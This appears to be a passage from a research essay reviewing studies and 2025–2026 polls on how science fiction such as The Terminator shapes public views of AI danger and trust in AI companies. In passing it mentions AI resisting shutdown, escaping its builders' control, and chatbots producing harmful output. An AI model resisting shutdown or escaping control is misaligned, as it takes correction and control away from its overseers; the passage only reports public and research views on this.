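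Critics had accused the campaigners of taking their fear from films. Gregory McNeal, writing in Forbes, called the phrase "killer robots" a scare tactic. Carpenter's survey, which she described on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, had tested whether such wording affected people's answers. Half the respondents read a question about "weapons" in dry military language, and the other half read about "lethal robots". A later question asked half of them about a campaign against "autonomous weapons" and the rest about one against "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference. Carpenter concluded that the campaigners were expressing a fear that people already had.

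The test could have missed a small effect. With 500 people in each group, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about six percentage points, so a label that turned three or four people in every hundred against the weapons might have gone unnoticed. One reader of the blog post suspected that such a comic-book phrase would make people belittle the issue. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test for that as well as for fear, and had found little of either. But if the phrase frightened some people and amused just as many others, the two effects would cancel out in the average. People may also think of the Terminator when they read about a machine that picks its own victims, whatever the question calls it.

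For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed their main events. She had already told a reader of the blog that, judging from her conversations with campaigners, the label was mostly a way to interest the media, and that it seemed to have worked. Newspapers illustrated articles about a possible UN treaty with robots from films. The campaigners sometimes used film references themselves. In February 2014, the month a new *RoboCop* film came out, the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, published "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" on its website, and in May she wrote "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" for Human Rights Watch. Using the films got the campaigners press coverage, but Carpenter found no sign that it frightened voters.

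### What Young and Carpenter found

After the 2013 survey tested the effect of a phrase, Young and Carpenter went on to test the effect of films, as they explain in Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and franchises, several of which featured killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample got the list before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half got it afterwards. The researchers also varied the label for the weapons again, and they measured opposition to the weapons.

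The label again made no difference, even after the researchers adjusted for other influences on people's attitudes. Seeing the list of films first had no significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, especially if they had just gone through the list. Only the most devoted fans showed this pattern.

Young and Carpenter could control who saw the list first, but not who had seen the films. People who are already uneasy about intelligent machines may seek out films about them. Fans also differ from other people in ways unrelated to robots. In the 2013 survey, men were slightly more likely than women to oppose the weapons. If men also watch more science fiction, heavy viewers will look more opposed even if the films had no effect on them. Researchers can adjust for sex, but not for every trait that makes someone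 a fan.

The order of the questions is better evidence. Nothing about a fan determined whether they saw the list first, so if those who did were more opposed, thinking about the films probably changed their answers. The weakness is the small number of fans. If one person in ten counted as a fan, each half of the sample would include about 50 fans, and chance could produce a gap of nearly 20 percentage points between the two groups. Young and Carpenter call the effect on fans strong, but their article gives no figure for it. When researchers find no effect in a whole sample but find one in a small part of it, they need to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

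Young and Carpenter suggest that popular culture may not have much effect on attitudes to foreign policy. Their experiment can't support that conclusion, because it tested what happens when people are thinking about the films, not what they would believe if the films had never been made. If most Americans already think of *The Terminator* when a pollster mentions armed robots, a list of films wouldn't remind them of anything new, and the result would be the same whether or not the films had shaped their opinions.

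Opposition to killer robots may also influence which science fiction people talk about. In *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, Carpenter (2013) pointed out that armed robots on screen do not always rise up against humanity. The android in *Terminator 2*, for example, protects the Connors. She was more interested in why people talk so much about the uprisings when they have so many other stories to choose from. She guessed that they already worry about letting machines kill and pick films that match that worry.

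*A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on science fiction and AI, describes a 2010 study in which Jenny Kitzinger interviewed scientists and policymakers and analysed documents and media coverage. Kitzinger concluded that science fiction gave the scientists an alibi. They could attribute the public's fears to films and dismiss them without discussion, yet they considered science fiction a respectable inspiration for experts. This is dismissal by resemblance, applied to a whole population. Supporters of autonomous weapons did much the same when they called the campaign scaremongering, although the opponents in Carpenter's survey had most often objected that machines lack human judgement.

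### Horowitz's objection

Although the label and the list of films made little difference, an experiment by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, shows that people's minds were not made up. Horowitz first repeated a version of Carpenter's question and found less opposition than she had, with 48 per cent opposed, 38 per cent in favour and 15 per cent unsure. Other respondents, who read that the weapons would protect American troops or would work better than the alternatives, were more favourable. Horowitz concluded that public opposition depended on context, and that it was too early to say the weapons offended the public conscience.

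Carpenter replied in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). Her main complaint was that Horowitz's questions were leading. He had presented the weapons' advantages as facts, and had never asked people to imagine dead civilians or a robot out of control. If she had described weapons that "turned on their masters", she wrote, he would have been the first to object. She also thought that people's answers after hearing how useful the weapons are do not show what their conscience permits, because conscience is what holds people back even when something is useful.

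Horowitz (2016), in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, answered that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had told some respondents that autonomous weapons were no better than other weapons. His only reason for leaving out a version in which they were worse was that he expected it to increase the opposition Carpenter had already demonstrated. He argued that most people know very little about autonomous weapons, so a neutral question gets an instinctive reaction that may not last once politicians start making their case. Even a neutral question is flawed, since someone who dislikes all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones. Carpenter replied in the comments that she had nothing against survey experiments but objected to what he inferred from this one, which she said had asked people "to turn their consciences off" while they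 answered.

Carpenter makes the stronger argument about conscience, but Horowitz's results are more useful for judging the films. Opinion shifted when people read a sentence about protecting troops, but not when they read the words "killer robots". The samples and questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but people seem to respond more to a description of what a weapon does than to its name. Unfortunately, neither tested a scenario in which the weapons attack the people who control them, which would have come closest to measuring a fear of rogue AI. Later experiments have also found that support depends on context. According to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, almost all of them surveyed Americans, and many described attacks on terrorists, which may have raised approval.

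### Showing people pictures and films

The closest thing to the trial that skluug's readers wanted took place in March 2020 and dealt with AI in general. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, surveyed 1,936 American adults. Everyone read a short definition of AI. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, that it "could spell the end of humanity", both statements, or neither. They also randomly assigned them to see the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film; Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants; two friendly-looking robots; or no picture. Participants then rated their support for developing AI, funding it with public money and banning it, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (strongly against AI) to 4 (strongly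 in favour).

The pictures had no significant effect by themselves. This is firmer evidence than Carpenter's test of the label, because the groups were about as large and the scale was finer. If the film villains had lowered support by even a fifth of a point on average, the survey would probably have detected it. The written statements had a slightly larger effect. People who read the hopeful one averaged 2.59 and people who read the gloomy one 2.41, but neither group differed significantly from those who read nothing, who averaged 2.50.

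The pictures seemed to affect support when they matched the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the voice assistants next to the hopeful statement, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw Skynet and Ultron next to the gloomy one. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people needed the text to interpret the pictures. The effect was small, and the gap between 2.70 and 2.22 probably overstates it, because these were the two most extreme of sixteen groups, each with around 120 people, and chance tends to exaggerate extremes.

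Still, this result mildly supports skluug's view. Piper had worried that thinking of *Terminator* would make the risk seem ridiculous. But people who saw a Terminator beside a warning about the end of humanity supported AI less than people who read the same warning with any other picture or with none, which is hard to explain if the picture made the warning seem ridiculous. The experiment didn't measure whether they understood the risk any better.

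In one psychology experiment, some participants watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others watched a different film. Those who saw the robot came away with a clearer idea of what humanoid robots are. Participants with a clearer idea also connected such robots more closely with themselves, but this is only a correlation, because the researchers assigned the films but didn't control how clear people's ideas were. A clear idea can still be wrong, such as the idea that an AI is safe until it becomes conscious, and this is a problem for the familiarity argument.

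Dystopian fiction can also make people readier to justify radical political action, especially violence. Jones and Paris found this effect in all three experiments in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018). The stories did not make people trust politics less or feel that taking part in it was pointless, although critics of the genre commonly expect both. Jones and Paris were not studying films about AI, and finding violence justifiable is a long way from committing it. But their results show that even reasonable expert predictions about what a story teaches can be wrong, since these gloomy stories seem to have come closer to rousing people than to making them give up.

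### Surveys of viewers

All these experiments measured what people said soon after a single exposure. They can show that a story or picture caused a change, but not whether the change lasted a week or what effect thirty years of films have had. To study longer-term effects, researchers mostly rely on surveys of what people watch and think. Two surveys published in 2022, one by Paul Brewer's team at the University of Delaware and the other by Karim Nader and colleagues, found that knowing how much science fiction someone watches makes it a little easier to predict their view of AI. UDaily's *Artificial intelligence*, the university's report on a survey by Brewer's team, calls science fiction one of many factors.

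Like Young and Carpenter's comparison of fans with other people, these surveys can't show whether the films changed the viewers or the viewers picked films that suited them. Counting films also treats each one as if it had a single message. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* reports a study that classed six of twelve films as broadly positive about robots and six as broadly negative. The negative films included *Terminator* and *Artificial Intelligence*, in which the robot is a small boy who wants his mother to love him. A viewer who felt sorry for the boy would still count as having seen a negative depiction of robots. The researchers collected responses at a ticketed film event in London where one of them was demonstrating a robot, so the participants are very unlikely to have been typical of the public.

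More recent work has not settled the question. Pintér's review, which covers research up to 2025, concludes that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI, but that its effect on them is complex and depends heavily on context. Bode et al. (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, noted that researchers still knew relatively little about whether stories about AI influence different publics, partly because most studies covered a single country. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, also consider the effects under-researched, and turned to interviews with young adults instead. The most useful study would record what the same people watch and believe over many years, and would have to start with children who have not yet encountered stories like *The Terminator*.

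None of these researchers asked people what they thought of AI's builders. Bingaman and colleagues asked about developing, funding and banning AI, but a person may want a ban because they fear the machines or because they fear the companies. Jones and Paris measured trust only in politics. Nobody surveyed the builders to see whether those who had watched more films were more careful.

The comments in Carpenter's 2013 survey come nearest. One undecided respondent wrote that promising ideas tend to end up with "corrupt or dangerous people with bad intentions". Many opponents of the campaign for a ban were more trusting. They did not object to a ban itself, but thought that only the military should make such decisions. They were leaving the danger to the people who knew most about it, which is also what people should do according to the familiarity argument. Carpenter's figures show that people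 in the military were more opposed to the weapons than the public was.

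## Sixty students in Budapest describe the future of AI

Vicsek and Pinter, of Corvinus University of Budapest, interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes, whereas the people who explained their views on killer robots to Carpenter each wrote a short comment. Half the students were interviewed between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the rest between October 2024 and February 2025. None was taking a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and none worked in IT. Only 15 said they liked science fiction.

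Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether science fiction makes people afraid of AI. Vicsek and Pinter separated what people can imagine from what they expect. Their interviewers asked each student to describe a very good and a very bad long-term future with AI and robots, without asking how likely either was, and separately asked what the student thought would really happen. The familiarity argument conflates imagining with expecting when it infers that people who know the story think it possible, since a person can describe a robot uprising in detail without expecting one.

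### What the students could imagine

Most of the students drew on films to describe the bad future. One described a world in flames, with people fighting robots and living under a machine dictatorship, and added that this probably came from some film whose title he didn't know. Many thought first of *The Terminator*. About a third used a film as shorthand and expected the interviewer to fill in the rest. One woman just answered, "Like the Matrix!" Elsewhere in the interview she said that it was the first picture that came to her, although on reflection she didn't believe things would happen that way. Her answers fit Yudkowsky's description of how a film can come readily to mind even when people don't believe it.

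The students' descriptions of good futures were shorter and vaguer than their descriptions of bad ones, and mentioned better hospitals, safer countries and robots that do the washing-up. More than half the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. The few films they mentioned as hopeful examples included *Elysium*, in which the rich live on a space station and leave everybody else on a ruined Earth.

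Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and would like to see more hopeful stories. One effort to produce them is a contest for television scripts about fair uses of AI, which the Future of Life Institute helps to run, according to Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* called for realistic stories instead, and those would do more than utopias to help people judge the danger. None of the students whom Vicsek and Pinter quote explains why the machines would turn on anybody, which a realistic story might teach them.

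Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted, partly because the interviews were long and interviewers asked them to describe the worst future they could imagine. When *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected Americans' metaphors for AI, only about 8 per cent drew on robots from films and science fiction, slightly fewer than compared AI to a tool such as a calculator. Pintér (the same person as Pinter) reports in his Hungarian review that 11 per cent of people named a fictional AI such as HAL when Nader and colleagues asked them to describe AI in one word. People seem to bring up science fiction much more often when asked how AI could go wrong than when asked what it is.

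### Knowing *The Terminator* without having seen it

"I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it", one student said. Another never watched science fiction and picked up the idea of a machine takeover from other people and jokes on the internet. Vicsek and Pinter also mention memes and stock photographs. These students can't learn from a meme why Skynet attacks, so they know the story only in the weakest sense. The same may be true of many of the people described as forewarned in the familiarity argument.

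Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them referred to it anyway. Vicsek and Pinter take this as a sign that people may draw on the films without noticing. That is plausible, but mentioning a film is weak evidence of being influenced by it, since people also bring up *The Terminator* to call it nonsense.

### A danger for the next century

Only six students called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. The typical view was that the films contain some truth but exaggerate it enormously. Several students said films exaggerate because nobody will watch a film without conflict. They had recognized what Bostrom calls good-story bias on their own and were correcting for it when they judged the films.

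Students who thought that something like the films' catastrophes might happen typically put it 100 to 200 years away. This may be partly because the interviewers asked about the next 50 to 100 years, and anyone who finds the films far-fetched but not impossible is likely to choose a later date.

AI researchers expect powerful systems much sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which their median estimate was a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2047, although when asked about automating all labour, they gave a date more than 69 years later. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median date for the first general AI system on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2055 in January 2022, during the first round of interviews in Budapest, to 2033 by June 2025, soon after the second. Vicsek and Pinter give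 one range for all their students, so we can't tell whether the students' dates moved too. Human-level AI won't necessarily cause a catastrophe, but if it could, people who expect the danger in 2150 will start preparing too late.

Vicsek and Pinter point to psychological research suggesting that people do less about threats that seem remote. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a study of hikers affected by wildfires, lists three kinds of remoteness besides time: distance in space, distance between oneself and other people, and distance between real and imagined things. A robot uprising that someone knows from films is both remote in time and imaginary. Making the uprising seem sooner might not be enough to make people act, though, because the same study reports little evidence that making climate change feel closer is enough.

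People set AI danger aside more often because of other priorities than because they think it is far off. In 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. According to Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*, 36 per cent of the people who disagreed with the statement thought other problems mattered more, and 7.9 per cent said that AI was not a threat yet.

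Vicsek and Pinter also worry that dramatic but distant dangers distract from present ones such as biased software and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about threats to humanity's existence raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people considered more likely throughout. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, such headlines could still distract the institutions that set budgets and write regulations.

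### After ChatGPT

In the earlier interviews, many students had used nothing more advanced than a voice assistant such as Siri, which they didn't regard as real AI. Films were often their main source of ideas. By the later interviews, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions by software. The earlier students often assumed that machines would not be creative in the foreseeable future, if ever, but by 2024 hardly any students still thought so.

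Students drew different conclusions from using AI. Some felt that the films had become more believable now that a chatbot could talk so fluently, while others felt that using one showed how much the films exaggerated. A chatbot that helps with an essay is poor evidence either way about systems that plan and act.

Vicsek and Pinter interviewed different people in each round and give no separate counts, so the size of the change is unclear. But if a few months of using ChatGPT can reduce the influence of films on students' views of AI, years of building such systems may do the same for engineers. Their beliefs about rogue AI may then depend more on what they see at work than on films about Skynet.

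### Laughing at the danger

A few students found the constant hostility of screen robots so excessive that they became more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter call this a boomerang effect and infer that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns resemble film plots. If so, ordinary people would be doing the same as the scientists and commentators in the earlier examples. However, Vicsek and Pinter did not count how many students reasoned this way, and they do not describe anyone rejecting a researcher's warning as science fiction.

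Discussions of other technologies provide more direct evidence. *Science fiction fears?* (Hughes and Kitzinger, 2008) analysed 20 group discussions with 133 people in England and Wales about genetically modified food, stem cells and cloning, and nanotechnology. In these conversations, a resemblance to fiction made a fear easier to dismiss. One participant said the phrase "Franken foods" always made her laugh because it suggested monster carrots chasing people down the street. Others laughed at Prince Charles for worrying about "grey goo", the idea that tiny robots might run amok and take over the world.

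Participants found hopeful fiction much more believable. *Star Trek* had shown flip phones before anyone owned one, so some expected other gadgets from films to become real, and several looked forward to self-parking cars. Hughes and Kitzinger found that participants repeatedly judged the benefits in science fiction realistic and the dangers fanciful. If AI's builders watch films the same way, they could treat the machine in a story as a forecast and the disaster as entertainment. Zuckerberg's enthusiasm for the metaverse would fit that pattern.

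Only one group of participants clearly mistook fiction for fact. They had never heard of stem cell research, guessed that it concerned the stems of plants, and took their idea of human cloning entirely from films. They ended by asking scientists to educate them. People in other groups who thought a fictional danger might come true cited real events in support, such as the thalidomide scandal, mad cow disease and the atomic bomb. Films helped them picture the danger, but they believed it was possible because of these events. The students in Budapest had no comparable AI disaster to cite, which may be one reason they accepted only a weaker version of what the films showed.

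Vicsek and Pinter agree with Kitzinger that audiences think critically about science fiction. They add that someone can recognise a film as unrealistic and still have no other future in mind. Both claims may be right, but critical viewers can still misjudge which parts of a film are realistic. The students were sensible to discount robot armies, yet the same scepticism could lead them to discount the idea of an AI resisting shutdown, which researchers take seriously.

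### What nobody asked about the builders

The interview guide that Vicsek and Pinter describe has no question about the people who make AI, so the students were not asked whether builders understand the danger, would stop if they saw it coming, or should be trusted. One student came close to discussing builders when he complained that people "keep going blindly into a techno-optimistic future" and are not developing technology for a future they want. His complaint suggests little confidence in the builders' foresight, but he was talking about society in general.

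The students don't represent AI's builders either, since Vicsek and Pinter deliberately left out those most likely to become builders. Nor do they represent the public much more reliably, because they were a small group of educated young people in one city, and researchers disagree about whether such people are unusually calm about AI. Vicsek and Pinter cite evidence that younger and better-educated people may fear it less, while Pintér's review describes an Italian survey in which people born between 1997 and 2003 feared it far more than older people did.

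The review also covers a study by Kumar and Rukmini of 128 engineering students, who are closer to being builders. The students watched science fiction films, read an article about people interacting with robots, and answered questions. Nearly half considered a takeover by technology realistic, and a substantial share rejected the idea. Pintér regrets that the study does not show what the students thought beforehand, so we can't tell how much the films contributed. The study also does not show whether those who considered a takeover realistic would work differently as engineers.

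Hughes and Kitzinger did not ask about AI, but their participants said a lot about the makers of other technologies. Some used Frankenstein to describe scientists as arrogant, greedy or dangerously curious, the opposite of what we would expect from the familiarity argument. The groups worried most about GM food, although they could hardly name a film or novel about it, and least about nanotechnology, which many knew only from fiction. Their objections to GM food came largely from the news: large foreign companies such as Monsanto were behind it, and nobody had asked the public. When one man offered *The Day of the Triffids*, a story about walking killer plants, as an example of GM fiction, another member of his group said the scary part was a crop that drives a multinational's profits.

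## Polls on AI danger and on trust in the companies that build it

Hughes and Kitzinger's participants brought up Monsanto because they could talk about whatever bothered them, whereas pollsters choose the topics in advance. This makes the answers easy to count but very sensitive to the wording of the question. In 2025 and 2026, pollsters asked Americans about AI catastrophes and about AI companies, usually in separate questions. Someone can fear AI and trust the companies that build it, or the other way round, so the two sets of answers are best examined separately before combining them.

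### From 16 to 73 per cent

Between 16 and 73 per cent of Americans seem to fear that AI could wipe out humanity, depending on the poll. The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the lowest from an August 2025 YouGov survey. YouGov's *AI* (2026) and The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), both from the first half of the year, fall in between.

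| Poll | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 September 2026 | Are you concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival"? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov | 1,099 US adult citizens, 31 March to 2 April 2026 | Are you concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race"? | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
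| The Argument | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May to 3 June 2026 | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| YouGov | 1,128 US adult citizens, 14 to 16 August 2025 | Which of these are most likely to cause human extinction? Choose up to three | 16% chose robots or AI |

It is easier to be concerned about something that "could potentially threaten" survival than about something that "will" end the human race, because the first may never happen. People can also be concerned about an event they think unlikely, which is why they buy fire insurance. This helps explain why fewer people call extinction likely than say they are concerned about it. The answer options also matter, since YouGov let people answer "not sure", and 18 per cent did, while nearly everyone in Quinnipiac's poll took a side. Without the unsure, YouGov's 45 per cent becomes 54, still about 20 points below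 Quinnipiac's figure.

The 16 per cent is low partly because respondents could choose only three options, which also included nuclear war (55 per cent), climate change (34), pandemics (26) and asteroids (22). This format can also mislead people about who is worried. Republicans chose AI more often than Democrats, by 18 per cent to 12, but 56 per cent of Democrats had used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12 per cent of Republicans. In a separate survey about technology in general, with no limit on choices, YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, by 46 per cent to 37.

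Overall, 41 per cent were concerned about "a technology", compared with 45 per cent for AI. This is odd, because AI is a technology, so anyone concerned about AI should also be concerned about "a technology". The four-point difference between the two surveys may be chance, but we would also expect it from the availability heuristic, since the word "AI" brings a story to mind and "a technology" does not.

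Timing complicates the comparison, because Quinnipiac's poll came out in September 2026, after the July incident at OpenAI that became known as "Skynet Day" and in the same month that Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Other polls that September also found widespread fear. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

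The best way to tell whether events or question wording explain a difference between polls is to ask the same question repeatedly. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults its question about the end of the human race and found 46 per cent concerned. The figure was almost the same in spring 2026, after chatbots had become part of everyday life, although it had moved in between, since YouGov reported an increase after March 2025. Only another round of the same question, after July 2026, could show how much of Quinnipiac's 73 per cent is due to events.

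### Extinction against other worries

Far more people worry about less dramatic harms than about extinction. In the spring 2026 survey, YouGov also showed each person ten of fifteen possible effects of AI. Of those who saw each item, 81 per cent were concerned about deepfakes, 76 per cent about AI replacing human jobs and 74 per cent about the concentration of power in technology companies. The figure for extinction was 45 per cent.

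Eighty per cent were concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", which is close to Christiano's first scenario and to the gradual handover of the bombers and missiles in *Terminator 2*. When YouGov asked the same people whom they trusted more to make decisions about deadly force, 53 per cent chose America's military leaders, 3 per cent chose the military's AI systems and 16 per cent trusted both equally. Many people seem to worry about handing control to machines without worrying about extinction, or without connecting the two.

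YouGov's panel is made up of volunteers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania used a randomly selected panel, which is generally more reliable, and interviewed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July 2026. It asked what effect AI would have over the next ten years. Sixty-nine per cent expected harm to privacy, 61 per cent to children's safety online, 58 per cent to jobs and 51 per cent to the accuracy of news and information. Annenberg did not ask about extinction, so its survey confirms only that the everyday worries are widespread.

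Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54 per cent expected its overall effect on the country to be negative, compared with 29 per cent of heavy users. This may be because using AI reassures people, or because people who dislike AI avoid it.

When Quinnipiac asked people to choose between two dangers, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so. A third is a large share to be more worried about something like Skynet than about criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. But the first answer covered any humans, so someone who suspects the AI companies of wanting too much power could reasonably have chosen it.

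Open questions get different answers. *Americans on AI, in their own words* (Slingshot Strategies, 2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults between 23 March and 3 April. When asked broadly how they felt about AI, the largest group, 33 per cent, were concerned but had mixed feelings. Their most common worries were a lack of regulation, lost jobs and misinformation. Extinction was not among them, though 45 per cent of people said it worried them when YouGov asked about it by name in the same few weeks.

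Even people who expect AI to cause human extinction may not treat it as urgent. Only 6 per cent of the voters in The Argument's poll listed AI as one of their two most important issues. Another 25 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but did not list it. Fewer than one in ten of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two. Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's polling, argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives.

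Voters may also put other issues first because they expect the catastrophe in 150 years, as some of the students did, or because they think politicians can't prevent it. Some may have said "likely" without meaning much by it. Whatever the reason, voters who say the danger is real are often unwilling to give something up to reduce it. The familiarity argument depends on AI's builders being different in this respect.

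### An old fear and a friendlier machine

People were uneasy about AI and distrusted those in charge of it before ChatGPT, when the companies building it were much less famous. In 2019 Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal published a nationally representative survey of the British public that presented eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four gloomy. Only the stories of AI making life easier and AI extending life excited more people than they worried. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. Respondents also felt they had no control over how AI developed, and some blamed the power of companies and governments.

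Americans' ideas of what AI is like then became friendlier for a while. *From tools to thieves* surveyed about 1,000 people a month between May 2023 and August 2024, with a few gaps, asking them to complete the sentence "AI is like". It sorted most of the 11,790 usable answers into 20 groups, including a tool, a friend, a library, a thief and a god. It also used language models to score every answer for warmth, competence and human-likeness. "AI is a teacher", for example, counts as human-like because "he is a teacher" is a much more probable sentence than "it is a teacher".

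On average, the metaphors portrayed AI as warm and competent. Over the period, warmth rose by 41 per cent and human-likeness by 34 per cent. Together, the metaphors and scores explained about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI. People who compared AI to a thief trusted it less.

Gallup (2026) reported that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, also found concern rising among the young, and reported that about half of all Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. The metaphor study ended in 2024, so it does not cover this change.

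It also measured trust in the technology, which is a poor guide to trust in the people who make it. In YouGov's spring survey, 47 per cent of Americans trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information. About half as many trust the people who run AI companies.

### Trust in the companies

Quinnipiac asked Americans how much trust they had in the leaders of AI companies. Three per cent said a lot, 21 per cent some, 29 per cent not so much and 45 per cent none at all. Since 73 per cent were concerned about human survival and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders, at least 47 per cent must have given both answers.

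A Reuters/Ipsos poll came closer to the fourth step of the familiarity argument, on adequate precautions. According to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026), nearly three in four respondents said that technology firms were not doing enough to prevent harm. "Harm" could mean anything from deepfakes to extinction, so some respondents may have had no view on rogue AI. But those who gave this answer did not believe that the builders had every danger under control.

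Much of the public thinks AI companies want both power and progress. In a poll of 13 to 15 May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies and developers were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. Seventy-eight per cent said the companies wanted to give themselves more power, and the same share said they wanted to replace human workers. Seventy-one per cent said they wanted to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49 per cent thought they wanted both power and such advances, a mix of motives that fits Nathan in *Ex Machina* fairly well.

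People would also rather not leave decisions about AI to the companies that build it. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked 2,000 adults who should determine how advanced AI develops. The companies developing it came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI and may have chosen questions that suit its case, but its result agrees with Quinnipiac's.

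### The question that pollsters leave out

It is hard to find a poll that asks whether AI developers understand their own systems or the danger. The 30 questions that YouGov published from its spring survey cover how good AI is at surgery, stand-up comedy and judging court cases, but not whether its makers understand how it works. Annenberg asked about household utility costs, but not about developers' understanding.

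Questions about trust are only a partial substitute, because people can distrust a company for different reasons. One person may think its leaders are like Miles Dyson, who meant well but didn't know what he was building, while another may think they are like the cigarette companies, which knew their product was harmful. Both would tell Quinnipiac that they had little trust in the leaders, though only the first thinks the leaders lack understanding.

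A trust question can still set a rough upper limit on how many Americans think that the leaders understand the danger and have it under control. People who think so would presumably say that they trust the leaders at least somewhat, so they are probably no more than about 24 per cent of Americans. The limit is rough because a person could trust the leaders to prevent a rogue AI but not to protect jobs or privacy. Quinnipiac asked about leaders, so its figure does not measure what people think of the engineers.

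A pollster would do better to ask whether the people who run AI companies understand how a system might escape their control, and whether they would delay a profitable product to prevent it. People who see the builders as Dyson would say they don't understand the danger but would delay the product if they did. Those who see them as cigarette companies would say they understand it but wouldn't delay. Anyone persuaded by the familiarity argument would answer yes to both questions.

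Slingshot Strategies quoted Elon Musk's warnings that AI was an existential risk and more dangerous than nuclear warheads, and then asked people whether they trusted him to manage the risks. A majority did not, even though he clearly knew the story of dangerous AI and said it could come true. Several people pointed out, unprompted, that he was building AI while warning about it. A significant minority did trust him, saying that his intelligence and track record put him in a better position than most.

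That is a hard test for the familiarity argument, but other things could have influenced the answers. Slingshot had also asked the same people about an incident in which Musk's chatbot, Grok, produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. If that question came first, as it does in the published results, it probably made their answers about Musk less favourable. People also have strong opinions about Musk, and Slingshot found that their view of Grok depended more on how they already felt about him than on the product. Most of them knew too little about the AI companies to tell them apart, so the question may not work as well for any other builder.

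### Who should answer for harm

Researchers have also asked people whom they would hold responsible for harm involving AI. In YouGov's spring survey, about half said that the company and the user should both be legally responsible if someone used an AI system to create libellous content or content that encouraged self-harm. Including those who held only the company responsible, 67 per cent said it was at least partly responsible for libel and 74 per cent for encouraging self-harm. Presumably even more people would blame the company if a rogue AI acted against everyone's wishes, because no user would have asked for what it did.

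*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which people overwhelmingly blamed developers or users when an algorithm caused harm, and another in which Americans gave governments and individuals significantly more responsibility for governing AI than they gave corporations. A person can hold both views, because blaming a company for harm is different from relying on it to prevent that harm. They might expect the government to prevent an accident and the company to pay for it if one happens.

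Li and colleagues also ran a survey to find out which failures people notice. They wrote 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, based on real incidents, and had eight experts agree on what had gone wrong in each. In one, a user cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks Waso for nut-free recipes. The researchers then gave scenarios to 960 Americans and asked about the failures, the risks and who should deal with them. Many participants wanted users and the public to act, as well as governments and companies.

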